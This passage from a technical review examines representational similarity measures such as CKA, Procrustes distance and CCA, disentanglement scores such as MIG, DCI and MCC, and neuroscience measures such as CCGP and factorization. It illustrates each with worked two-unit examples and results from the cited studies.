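CKA can also collapse when almost nothing has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens if two representations are identical except that some of the points in one of them have moved. When a single point x moves ever further away, linear CKA approaches

‖x‖²√D / ((*n* − 1) × average ‖xᵢ‖²),

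where *n* is the number of inputs and D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² is an effective number of dimensions. In the two-unit example, D is 2 and all four points of X have the same length, so the limit is √2/3, or 0.47. With 2,500 copies of each input, it is about 0.0001, even though 9,999 of the 10,000 responses are the same.

The Procrustes angle shares this weakness with CKA, and its cosine falls to about 0.01 in the larger example. Canonical correlation is less affected in a wide layer. Weighted sums perpendicular to the movement don't change, so all but one of the canonical correlations stay at 1.

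Davari and colleagues took a trained image network and moved the last hidden layer's responses to one class of images, without crossing the boundaries between classes. The same linear classifier could still classify the images from either version with over 90% accuracy, but CKA between the two versions fell almost to 0. Moving the response to a single image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA drastically, though that response had to move much further. Such outliers also occur naturally. Davari and colleagues cite a finding that a few dominant inputs caused the large blocks of apparently similar layers in CKA comparisons of very wide and deep networks.

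They could also produce almost any pattern of CKA scores. They retrained a network with 85.9% accuracy to keep its outputs while pushing the CKA between its layers towards a chosen target. Accuracy stayed at about 85.5% whether they made all the layers look alike or all look different, and between 85.3% and 85.7% when they drew a Christmas tree, a carrot or a sword in the grid of scores.

These networks had changed internally, so the change in CKA was justified. In one of them, the representations of some images from a single class had moved far away from all the others. But a low CKA does not show that two networks behave differently. A high CKA can also be misleading. The early layers of a trained network, an untrained network and a network that had memorised random labels had high CKA with one another, although their filters looked nothing alike.

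Armenta rescaled the units of three pretrained image networks in a way that leaves each network's function exactly the same. He drew each unit's factor at random between 0 and 2, repeated this 50 times per network and compared the last hidden layer before and after rescaling on 25,000 images. CKA averaged 0.90 to 0.94, distance correlation 0.91 to 0.97 and RSA 0.84 to 0.96. CKA was 0.36 to 0.54 between different architectures and at most 0.06 between a network and an untrained version of itself. CKA therefore ranked the pairs correctly but did not show that the rescaled network was equivalent to the original.

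Procrustes distance reached 23–30% of its largest possible value. Armenta reports only about 1% of the same maximum for soft matching distance, but that distance is divided by the square root of the number of units. Multiplying by that square root gives about 38%. The same figure follows from the random factors, since (factor − 1)² averages 1/3 and factor² averages 4/3, and √((1/3)/(1 + 4/3)) is 0.38.

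A matching score that uses correlations would give exactly 1, and so would CCA. But CCA would also give 1 after a rotation, which a ReLU network generally cannot undo.

### Benchmarks with many measures

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) applied six tests to 24 measures, using 14 architectures and seven data sets of graphs, text and images. Two tests take networks that differ only in their seed and check whether lower similarity goes with larger differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three tests compare groups of networks whose training differed in the share of random labels, in how reliably an artificial clue revealed the label, or in how much the data were altered. A measure should rate networks as more similar within a group than between groups. The last test checks whether similarity falls as two layers of one network get further apart.

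The table gives each measure's place in the overall order for each type of data.

| Measure | Graphs | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| CKA | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| RSA | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours (Jaccard) | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, scaled | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| PWCCA | 22 | 17 | 16 |
| Correlation matching, one-to-one | 15 | 15 | 19 |
| Correlation matching, looser form | 12 | 9 | 20 |
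| Procrustes with permutations only | 16 | 10 | 18 |

No measure ranked first on every test. Distance correlation, which measures dependence using the distances between inputs, came closest, but most measures' ranks varied widely from test to test. The rankings also depended on preprocessing. When the matrices were not scaled to the same overall size, Procrustes distance rose from 10th to 5th on graphs and fell from 6th to 11th on images.

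The three measures that match units ranked between 9th and 20th, partly because of the layer-order test. On one image network, ResNet-18, the correlation between similarity and layer distance was 0.01 for one-to-one matching and 0.87 for CKA. The low correlation is a poor result for a general measure but a reasonable one for a measure of shared axes, because there is no particular reason to expect neighbouring layers to have the same tuning curves. On the same network, the looser form of matching tracked differences in predictions better than any other measure, at 0.45 compared with 0.30 for CKA.

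Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, judged eight measures by how well they reflected behaviour. They used 19 vision models, including untrained versions of four architectures, and trained a linear classifier on each model's activity for each of 20 data sets. They then compared the classifiers' decisions and errors.

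The first test was how well each measure separated groups of models, scored by d′, the gap between within-group and between-group similarity divided by their spread. Procrustes distance best separated trained from untrained models, with an average d′ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for ridge regression. Soft matching best separated convolutional networks from transformers, with a d′ of 1.61. Every behavioural measure clearly separated trained from untrained models, with a d′ of at least 1.68, but hardly separated the two architectures, with a d′ of at most 0.61.

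Correlation with behaviour followed the same pattern, at 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.66 for CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for ridge regression and 0.22 for CCA. This is good evidence for using Procrustes distance or CKA to predict which models will make similar decisions through a linear classifier.

### Why these tests reveal little about axes

The comparison is unaffected by the choice of axes, because the linear classifier's weights can undo any rotation. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on using a linear classifier, and that the arrangement of individual units would matter for a sparser readout that uses only a few of them.

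The same applies to the probes of Ding and colleagues. Randomly rotating every layer of every network would not change linear CKA's 99.3% accuracy in the layer-matching test. A measure can therefore score very well on all these tests even if it is insensitive to the axes. Axis-sensitive measures may even score worse, because two layers can support the same decisions with different axes.

A test of sensitivity to axes would need to pair a network with a copy whose representation has been rotated, with "different" as the right answer. CKA, Procrustes distance and CCA would fail on every pair because they ignore rotation. None of the six ReSi tests includes such pairs.

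Soft matching's success in separating convolutional networks from transformers could reflect differences in their axes or in their geometry, since the measure responds to both. Repeating the comparison with randomly rotated models would help distinguish these explanations.

### How many inputs a stable score needs

The upward bias of ordinary CKA can make unrelated representations look almost identical. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for the ordinary CKA of two matrices of random numbers. If both have *p* units and *n* inputs, it simplifies to

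CKA ≈ *p* / (*p* + *n* + 1).

With 10,000 units and 100 inputs, two meaningless matrices score 0.99. Lowering the score to 0.1 would take about 90,000 inputs.

Murphy and colleagues found the same problem when they compared image networks with brain scans of people viewing 720 pictures. Shuffling the order of the pictures in the brain data hardly lowered ordinary CKA. A debiased version, which removes each input's comparison with itself, gave about 0 for shuffled data and a small positive score for the correct order. They recommend running shuffled and random controls.

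*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models was stable with 10,000 ImageNet pictures, or ten per class. A version of CKA that depends mainly on close neighbours still varied slightly more with 30,000.

Brain recordings add a second problem, because they sample only some of the neurons. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that neither CKA nor squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator, meaning one whose errors average out to zero over repeated samples. They therefore studied a related distance, CKD, which divides each network's centred table of dot products by its number of units and then subtracts one table from the other. Its square does have an unbiased estimator, with a variance of at most a constant times

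CKD² × ε + ε², where ε = 1/M + 1/Nₓ + 1/N_y.

M is the number of inputs, and Nₓ and N_y are the numbers of sampled units. The rate does not depend on how many dimensions the inputs have, so natural images need not require far more data than simple patterns. But adding inputs cannot make up for sampling too few neurons. With 100 neurons from each brain and 1,000 images, ε is 0.021, and using 10,000 images lowers it only to 0.0201.

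*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) explains how to combine small experiments from laboratories that record different animals with different images. The laboratories should correct the terms in CKA's numerator and denominator for the sampling of both inputs and features, average each term across laboratories, and then divide. The remaining bias shrinks in proportion to the number of experiments, whereas averaging the finished CKA scores leaves the bias in place.

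## Scores that compare units with known factors

An experimenter who knows the factors behind a set of inputs can compare a network with those factors instead of with another network. Image datasets such as dSprites and Shapes3D allow this because a program generates each image from chosen values of factors such as shape, size and position. Rotation-invariant measures such as linear CKA don't work here because they cannot distinguish X from Y. Researchers have therefore developed scores that relate individual units to individual factors, mostly to evaluate variational autoencoders.

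### Identifying the fixed factor

Irina Higgins and colleagues proposed the β-VAE score in 2017, with the model of the same name. To compute it in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues choose a factor at random, fix its value and draw 64 pairs of images in which everything else varies. For each unit, they average the absolute difference between its responses to the two images in a pair. A linear classifier then predicts the fixed factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score.

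The FactorVAE score uses variances instead. It takes many batches of images, each sharing one factor's value, and finds the unit in each batch that varies least relative to its usual variance. It then matches each unit to the factor for which that unit most often varied least. The score is again the accuracy of the predictions, here of the shared factor from the least-varying unit.

Both scores are 100% for network X, whose units are *a* (position) and *b* (colour). They are 50%, or chance, for network Y, whose units (*a*+*b*)/√2 and (*a*−*b*)/√2 always change by equal amounts. But Y is a special case, because rotating X by 30 degrees instead of 45 gives units that change by different amounts, 0.87*a* + 0.50*b* and −0.50*a* + 0.87*b*. Unit 1 always varies less than unit 2 when position is fixed and more when colour is fixed, so both classifiers are right every time, even though both units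 still mix the two factors.

### Mutual information gap, SAP and modularity

Most of the other scores start from a table of how much each unit reveals about each factor. For the mutual information gap (MIG), the entries are mutual information, *I*, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the factor from knowing the unit's response. For each factor zₖ, one takes the gap between the two most informative units and divides it by the factor's entropy *H*, its total uncertainty:

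MIG = (1/*d*) Σₖ [*I*(best unit; zₖ) − *I*(second-best unit; zₖ)] / *H*(zₖ),

where *d* is the number of factors. In X, unit 1 carries one bit about position and unit 2 carries none. Position has an entropy of one bit, so the gap is 1, and the same holds for colour. In Y, unit 1 reveals the position when it is ±√2 and nothing when it is 0. Each happens half the time, so it carries half a bit. Unit 2 also carries half a bit, so MIG is 0.

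When mutual information is computed exactly, a rotation of one degree lowers MIG from 1 to 0, because each unit of X then takes a different value for each of the four inputs, and that value determines both factors. Locatello and colleagues estimate mutual information by sorting responses into 20 bins, which would be too coarse to detect so small a rotation.

The separated attribute predictability score (SAP) takes a similar gap, but in a table of how well each single unit predicts each factor by linear regression (R²). For the 30-degree rotation, the two units explain 75% and 25% of the variance in position, so the gap is 0.5. For discrete factors, SAP uses classifier accuracy instead. Network X would then score only 0.5, because a classifier using its irrelevant unit is still right half the time.

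Modularity uses the mutual information table in the other direction. For unit *i*, let θᵢ be its largest entry. The unit's score is

1 − (sum of its other squared entries) / (θᵢ²(*d* − 1)),

and modularity is the average over units. It is 1 for X and 0 for Y.

Scores can differ depending on whether they compare factors for each unit, as modularity does, or units for each factor, as MIG does. A network with units (*a*, *a*, *b*, *b*) is disentangled in the strict sense, since no unit carries more than one factor, and its modularity is 1. But its MIG is 0 because each factor has two equally informative units. If a network instead has one unit that carries 2*a* + *b* and one constant unit, its MIG is 1 even though the only informative unit mixes position and colour. That unit takes a different value for each input, so it reveals both factors, while the constant unit reveals neither.

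### DCI and the mean correlation coefficient

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. One trains a model, or probe, to predict each factor from all the units, and records the importance Rᵢⱼ of unit *i* for factor *j*. Dividing each unit's importances by their sum gives shares pᵢⱼ. Then

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ / log *d*, and disentanglement = Σᵢ wᵢDᵢ,

where wᵢ is the unit's share of all importance in the table. Dᵢ is 1 if the unit matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns, to test whether each factor depends on one unit. Informativeness measures how accurate the probe's predictions are.

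With a linear probe, the absolute weights can serve as importances. In X, each factor's importance is 1 for the matching unit and 0 for the other, so disentanglement and completeness are both 1. In Y, position is (unit 1 + unit 2)/√2 and colour is (unit 1 − unit 2)/√2. All four importances are therefore equal, so both scores are 0. Informativeness is perfect in both networks.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is one-to-one matching, with the factors in place of the second network and absolute correlations in place of signed ones:

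MCC = (1/*d*) max over pairings π of Σₖ |corr(zₖ, unit π(k))|.

It is 1 for X and 0.71 for Y. Researchers also use MCC to compare sparse autoencoders, with learned features in place of factors.

| Score | X | Y | X rotated by 30° | Units (*a*, *a*, *b*, *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE and FactorVAE scores | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| MIG | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAP, by regression | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
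| Modularity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DCI disentanglement, linear probe | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1 |
| R² of a linear readout from all units | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the control. Weighted sums of the units recover both factors perfectly from all of these networks, so the differences in the other rows come only from how the information is distributed across the units.

### Why images alone do not determine the factors

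Many VAE variants tried to separate the factors without labels by making the latent dimensions statistically independent. Locatello and colleagues proved that this cannot work in general. If z is a vector of two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution, there are infinitely many invertible functions *f* for which *f*(z) has the same distribution as z, although every component of *f*(z) depends on every factor.

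The proof constructs *f* from a rotation:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into a value from a standard Gaussian distribution.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, such as the Q that turns X into Y. A cloud of independent standard Gaussians is perfectly round, so the rotation does not change its distribution.
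4. Reverse the second step and then the first, which restores the original distribution.

If a program *g* draws images from z, another program can draw the same images from *f*(z) by first applying the inverse of *f* and then *g*. The images alone give a learner no evidence about which program produced them. If the learner's units separate the factors z, they mix the factors *f*(z), and vice versa.

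The theorem covers arbitrary image-drawing programs, so it does not rule out success on particular kinds of data. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success needs favourable assumptions, or inductive biases, in both the model and the data. The model has to be biased towards certain solutions, and those solutions have to include the true factors.

They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE variants, six regularization strengths, 50 random seeds and seven data sets. On average, the choice of variant explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Variant and regularization strength together explained 59%. The seed accounted for the rest, and because of it, models with poor settings often scored higher than models with good ones.

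Choosing good settings was also hard without labels. Locatello and colleagues picked the settings that scored highest on one seed and compared them with a randomly selected model on another seed. The chosen settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when the score and data set stayed the same, but in only 54.9% when both changed. The following year, Duan and colleagues published an agreement-based ranking that addressed this problem.

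All the scores except modularity correlated with one another, though weakly on some data sets. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores were closely related, as were MIG and DCI disentanglement. The 30-degree rotation suggests one reason for these pairings, since the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores are perfect there while MIG and DCI disentanglement are near 0. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) also reports systematic differences between the scores.

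### Why β-VAEs often find axes anyway

The training objective of a VAE combines the reconstruction error with a penalty that pulls the code towards a standard Gaussian distribution. A β-VAE multiplies the penalty by a number β, usually greater than 1. The standard Gaussian is symmetric under rotation, so rotating the code does not change the ideal objective. In 2018, *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* still described the cause of axis alignment as unknown.

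*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* traces axis alignment to the independent noise in each latent dimension, known as a diagonal posterior, which breaks rotational symmetry. For each image, the encoder sets a noise level for every dimension. Lower noise makes the reconstruction more accurate but increases the penalty, so the network has to divide a limited amount of precision among its dimensions.

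An example from the paper shows why rotation then matters. Suppose the decoder turns a code (*x*, *y*) into three pixels, 4*x*+*y*, −3*x*+*y* and 5*x*−*y*. Noise with standard deviations σₓ and σ_y adds an expected squared error of

(4² + 3² + 5²)σₓ² + (1² + 1² + 1²)σ_y² = 50σₓ² + 3σ_y².

If the precision budget fixes σₓσ_y at 1, the lowest possible error is 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5, reached with much less noise on *x* than on *y*. Rotating the code by 45 degrees doesn't change the noiseless images if the decoder undoes the rotation. But the two coefficients become 30.5 and 22.5, which raises the lowest error with noise to 2√(30.5 × 22.5), or about 52.4. The error rises because both dimensions now affect the image strongly, so the network cannot save precision on either.

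In general, the loss depends on the product of the lengths of the decoder's columns, where each column is the change in the image from a small change in one latent dimension. Rotating the code changes these lengths but not the volume that the columns span. For a given volume, the product is smallest when the columns are perpendicular, so training favours axes that change the image in perpendicular directions. If two such directions affect the image equally strongly, rotating between them does not change the loss, so this mechanism does not favour any particular axes.

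If the noise can be correlated across dimensions, it can rotate along with the code, which restores the symmetry. On dSprites, a β-VAE with such noise scored 0.12 for disentanglement, compared with 0.33 for the standard design and 0.09 for a plain autoencoder. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) reports that raising β on the same images improved disentanglement with independent noise but not with correlated noise. These experiments are good evidence for the explanation.

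The favoured axes still need not match the factors, as Zietlow and colleagues showed by altering images. On Shapes3D, their alterations reduced a β-VAE's MIG from 0.60 to 0.09. With unstructured noise of the same size, the MIG was 0.66, so the drop did not come from poorer image quality. The alterations slightly raised the MIG of a method that learns from the order of images in time, from 0.44 to 0.47.

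In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) count something as a factor only if, at every point, it changes the data in a direction perpendicular to the effects of all other factors. They prove that, under some technical conditions, images alone determine these factors up to their order and the scale used for each. The result requires that at most one factor be Gaussian if the factors are independent, and that every combination of their values be possible if they are dependent.

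This is better seen as an example of the kind of assumption the impossibility theorem calls for than as a challenge to the theorem, which is how Simon and colleagues present it. Real factors may not satisfy the assumption. In the two-pixel images with brightness 2(*a*+*b*) and *a*−*b*, a change in position moves the pixels along (2, 1) and a change in colour moves them along (2, −1). These directions are not perpendicular, so position and colour would not count as factors.

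The same images are a problem for label-free scores. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, vary one latent dimension at a time and record which features of the reconstructed data change. Their index of how well the dimensions separate agreed well with scores that use labels. But a VAE trained on the two-pixel images would probably do well on the index even though its latent dimensions are mixed, because each one controls a single pixel.

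### Stress tests with constructed codes

Having the labels does not make a score reliable. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the scores on codes that they constructed directly from known factors, so no failure could be due to poor training. Most tests used five factors and 1,000 samples, averaged over five seeds. They set four requirements:

- The score of a given code should not depend on how strongly the factors correlate.
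- A code should score 1 if it keeps every factor that can vary independently, and less if it loses one.
- Extra units should not change the score if the code identifies the factors equally well.
- A random code should score about 0.

No score met all four. The failures matter most for MCC, because 25 of the 62 papers in their survey of related research used it, while nine used R² and two used DCI.

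**Correlated factors.** In their experiments, MCC reached 0.97 for a code that still mixed the factors. Their analysis of a symmetric mixture explains how. For the units *a* + *b*/2 and *a*/2 + *b*, if the factors have variance 1 and correlation ρ, each unit's correlation with its own factor is

(1 + ρ/2) / √(1.25 + ρ).

The score is 0.89 when the factors are uncorrelated and 0.99 when ρ = 0.9. The high score is justified in one sense, because a mixture of position and colour tracks both when they nearly always agree. But the units are as mixed as before, and changing colour alone would still change both units.

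Joshi and colleagues state that MCC approaches 1 for mixed codes as the correlation approaches 1 or −1. Network Y is an exception because its second unit is the difference between the factors, which cancels what they share. Its MCC is the average of √((1+ρ)/2) and √((1−ρ)/2), which falls from 0.71 for uncorrelated factors to 0.60 at ρ = 0.9 and approaches 0.5 as ρ approaches 1. Correlation can therefore make MCC too high or too low, depending on the mixture.

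By contrast, DCI disentanglement separated mixed codes from unmixed ones, but it fell almost to 0 for moderately mixed codes, which made them hard to distinguish from codes with no usable information. R² did not change with the correlation, but it cannot distinguish X from Y.

In these tests, Joshi and colleagues measure the degree of mixing by κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which the mixing matrix stretches a vector. They treat κ = 1 as no mixing, but every rotation has κ = 1, including the one that turns X into Y. Their graphs of scores against κ therefore show how uneven stretching affects the scores, but not how rotation away from the axes does.

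**Missing factors.** MCC averages over matched pairs and ignores factors without a unit, so it was 1 even when a code kept only one of ten independent factors. Joshi and colleagues also prove that DCI disentanglement approaches 1 in this situation as the sample grows. No unit helps predict the missing factors, so they have zero importance and don't affect the weighted average.

Their experiments do not fully agree with that proof. Their overview reports a perfect DCI score when nine of ten factors are lost, but a more detailed graph shows the score declining as factors disappear. The type of probe may explain the difference. Many programs rescale each factor's importances to add up to 1, even when the probe cannot predict that factor, and these meaningless importances then lower the score. In either case, the loss shows directly in R², which is about 0.1 when one of ten independent factors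 is left.

Losing a factor is harmless if the remaining ones determine it. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with current flowing through a resistor. Sensors can measure the temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V, but two laws connect them:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR,

where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀ and α is a property of the material. The list has four factors but only two can vary freely. A code with one unit for temperature and one for current has lost nothing, since these two determine the resistance and the voltage.

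In the tests, R² and DCI did not penalise a code for missing a factor that depended on one other factor, as resistance depends on temperature. All the scores penalised a code for missing a factor that depended on two others jointly, as voltage does. Redundancy can also lower the score of a perfect code. If a network has one unit for each of the four quantities, a flexible probe can predict resistance from the temperature unit as well as from the resistance unit. Both units then have importance for more than one factor, so DCI disentanglement falls below 1.

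The score depends on which factors the experimenter lists. A unit that tracks voltage counts as a mixture of temperature and current if those are the only factors listed. Joshi and colleagues point out that the right list depends on what the representation is for, so it cannot be determined from the representation alone.

**More units than factors.** Duplicating units did not lower MCC, DCI or R², but MCC fell when several units each carried part of one factor. An angle, for example, may need two units, one for its sine and one for its cosine. Neither unit determines the angle alone, but both carry only that factor, so the code is disentangled in the strict sense. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1, while MCC was about 0.85 with two units per factor and 0.65 with ten.

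For codes that mixed all the factors linearly, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to 0.80 with ten, although the codes were no less mixed. MCC can also rise as units are added. Suppose 20 units point in evenly spaced directions in the plane of two independent factors. Neighbouring directions are 9 degrees apart, so each factor has a unit within 4.5 degrees of it, with a correlation of at least 0.997. MCC would be nearly perfect even though the units as a group have no preferred directions.

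**Random codes.** Across *n* inputs, an unrelated unit and factor have a sample correlation that typically differs from 0 by about 1/√*n*. MCC looks for the best match among *m* units, and the largest of *m* such correlations is roughly

√(2 log *m* / *n*),

with the natural logarithm. Measured scores were higher still. With half as many units as inputs and one unit per factor, pure noise had an MCC of 0.83, where the formula gives 0.48. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to the inaccuracy of the approximation in small samples. DCI rose moderately in some cases, while R² stayed near 0 because it uses inputs that the probe has not seen.

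The number of inputs matters far more than *m*/*n*, the ratio of units to inputs, because the number of units enters their formula only through its logarithm. The formula gives 0.48 for 10 units and 20 inputs, but only 0.05 for 4,096 units and 8,192 inputs, which have the same ratio. With 300 inputs, 4,096 units give 0.24. Their conclusion that the ratio governs the problem, and that MCC is unreliable when the ratio exceeds about 0.1, is therefore too simple.

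### Matching the score to the claim

Different claims about a network need different scores.

| Claim | Suitable score | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit carries at most one factor | Modularity or DCI disentanglement | R² for every factor, since these scores can overlook missing ones |
| Only one unit carries each factor | MIG, SAP or DCI completeness | Modularity, since one unit may carry several factors |
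| Each factor has its own matching unit | MCC | Correlations between factors, and the number of units |
| A weighted sum of units recovers each factor | R² on new inputs | None for this claim, but it does not test axes |

Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a random code with the same numbers of units, factors and inputs. This shows how much of a score could come from chance. But a random code has no information about the factors, so a network can easily beat it just by representing the factors in any orientation.

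Randomly rotated copies of X have an average MCC of 0.90, so a claim about axes also needs a rotation test.

The rotation should mix only the units that carry information. VAEs often leave some latent dimensions almost unused. Rotating these together with the active ones would spread the same factors over more units, which alone can change MCC and DCI. A plain autoencoder trained on the same data is a second baseline, since its objective does not favour any orientation. Zietlow and colleagues used this baseline, and the autoencoder's MIG on the original Shapes3D images was 0.06, a tenth of the β-VAE's.

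## Neuroscience measures of separated and mixed coding

Neuroscientists usually know the variables in an experiment because they set them, so they could apply MIG, DCI or MCC to a brain recording. But they mostly use their own measures, which suit noisy responses to a few conditions. Some of these measures depend on single neurons, while others depend only on the geometry of the whole population's responses.

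A neuron has pure selectivity if it responds to one variable and mixed selectivity if it responds to several. The mixing is linear if the response is a weighted sum of the variables, and nonlinear if the effect of one variable depends on another. In the two-unit example, both units of X are pure and both units of Y are linearly mixed. A unit with the response *ab* is nonlinearly mixed. Its response is +1 for red shapes on the right and blue shapes on the left, and −1 for the others.

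### Generalizing to unseen conditions

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, define cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) as follows:

1. Divide the experimental conditions into two equal groups, such as "right" and "left". Each such division is a dichotomy.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the groups, using only some of the conditions in each.
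3. Test it on the conditions left out of training.
4. Repeat this for the other choices of training conditions and average the accuracy.

Ordinary decoding also tests the classifier on new trials, but from the same conditions it was trained on. Bernardi and colleagues say that a population represents a variable in an abstract format if the variable's CCGP is significantly higher than it would be with the conditions at random positions in activity space.

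To test position in the two-unit example, one can train a classifier on the red shapes and test it on the blue ones. In X, the classifier that separates the red shapes with the widest margin checks whether unit 1 is positive, which also classifies the blue shapes correctly. In Y, the red shapes are at (√2, 0) and (0, −√2), so the widest-margin boundary is where the two units sum to zero. This boundary also separates the blue shapes correctly, which are at (0, √2) and (−√2, 0). The same holds for colour, so both networks have a perfect CCGP for both factors. A code can therefore be abstract even if no neuron is specialised for one variable.

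This calculation holds the other factor fixed during training. With only four conditions, one could also train on red shapes on the right against blue shapes on the left, but both position and colour would distinguish the two groups, so the training data would not determine which one the classifier should use. Including such pairs lowers the average to 75% in both networks.

The parallelism score measures the geometry more directly. Researchers pair each condition in one group with a condition in the other, take the vector between the mean responses in each pair, and compute how nearly parallel these vectors are. The score is the highest value over all ways of pairing the conditions. In Y, moving a shape from left to right adds (√2, √2) to the response whether the shape is red or blue, so the score for position is 1, as in X.

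Rotating the responses doesn't change either measure, but other linear maps can. If the units are (*a*+*b*, *b*), the vectors for position are still parallel, but a classifier trained on the red shapes puts its boundary at unit 1 = 1. Both blue shapes fall on the "left" side, so CCGP is 50%. However, Bernardi and colleagues first scale each neuron's responses to the same variance, which does depend on the choice of axes. This scaling makes no difference to X and Y, whose units all have the same variance.

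### Abstract variables in the monkey brain

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys: 629 in the hippocampus, 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex and 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The monkeys saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Every 50 to 70 trials, the correct action for every image switched without warning, so each trial belonged to one of two hidden contexts. Context, reward and action together defined eight conditions, which allow 35 balanced dichotomies.

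Just before each new image, linear classifiers could decode most of the 35 dichotomies in all three areas, but few had a high CCGP. Context and the previous trial's reward were abstract in all three areas. The previous action was decodable in the hippocampus but abstract only in the two frontal areas. After the image appeared, a classifier could still decode context in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but its CCGP was at chance. Few neurons responded to a single variable, and those that did contributed no more to the abstract format than other neurons.

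The link with behaviour is less convincing. When the monkeys made mistakes, CCGP for context fell significantly in all three areas, by 0.11 in the hippocampus and 0.07 in the two frontal areas. The estimated drops in ordinary decoding were 0.07, 0.06 and 0.05, but they were about three times as uncertain and not significant. The data therefore do not show that errors affect the geometry more than they affect decodable information.

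Bernardi and colleagues tested the measures on an artificial network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. Classifiers could decode all 35 dichotomies of the digits from the network's last hidden layer. Only the two it was trained on had a CCGP significantly above chance, so CCGP identified the variables the network had learned to use.

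Recordings from people also show mixed neurons alongside an orderly geometry. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, recorded hippocampal neurons while participants chased virtual prey with a joystick. The neurons responded to mixtures of the positions of the player, the prey and a predator, and to gaze direction.

### Factorization and invariance

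Vision researchers have developed two further scores, for properties such as an object's pose that have no simple pair of values. To calculate them for pose:

1. Take 100 scenes and make ten versions of each, changing only the object's pose.
2. Compute the variance of the responses across the ten versions, add it up over the units and average it over the scenes.
3. Average the ten responses to each scene. The 100 averages differ because of everything except pose. Find the principal components that explain 90% of their variance.
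4. Project the changes due to pose onto these components and compute their variance there.

factorization = 1 − (pose variance within those components) / (total pose variance).

Factorization is 1 if pose changes the response only in directions that the other properties don't affect. Invariance is high if pose changes the response much less than the other properties do. A network can therefore separate pose from identity by responding little to pose, which raises invariance, or by encoding the two in different directions, which raises factorization. A second version of the factorization score compares the covariance matrix produced by changes in pose with the one produced by changes in the other properties, and avoids the arbitrary 90% threshold.

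A rotation turns all these directions together, so neither score changes. The table compares the measures on three networks that all encode position and colour.

| Measure for position | X | Y | Units (*a*+*b*, *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCGP, training on one colour | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Parallelism score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Factorization | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weights of unit 1 on position and colour | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1, 1 |

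In macaques, both invariance and the factorization of object identity from other properties increased from visual area V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing. To test whether factorization helps decoding, the researchers rotated the average response to each object so that differences between objects overlapped more with the variation within each object. Invariance stayed the same, but object decoding became much worse in both areas. A rotation test instead rotates all the responses together, which would not have affected a linear decoder.

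They then measured factorization and invariance in many artificial vision networks, varying the background, lighting, camera viewpoint and object pose. They compared the networks with 12 data sets, six from macaques and six from humans, that covered V4, higher visual areas and behaviour. Networks with more factorization of any of the four properties tended to match brains and behaviour better. Invariance to background and lighting was also associated with a better match, but invariance to pose and viewpoint was not. The result held when they compared only networks with the same architecture, and when they calculated factorization from natural films.

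Factorization improved predictions of which networks would best match the brain even after the researchers accounted for classification accuracy, which also tends to be higher in networks that match the brain better. This is good evidence that factorization is a useful property of a model, though nobody has yet trained networks for factorization to test whether it causes the better match. It is not evidence about single neurons, because the comparisons with neurons and voxels used regression or dot products between responses. Like the factorization score, these measures do not change when the model's responses are rotated.

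### Scoring the selectivity of single neurons

A selectivity index scores one neuron for one variable. A common form is

(preferred response − other response) / (preferred response + other response),

where each response is an average over all trials with that value of the variable. With the biases that keep X and Y nonnegative, unit 1 of X has an index of 1 for position and 0 for colour, while both units of Y have an index of 0.5 for both. The index depends on the baseline as well as the tuning. If unit 1 of X fires at 10 for right and 8 for left, its index for position is only 0.11, although it is still purely selective.

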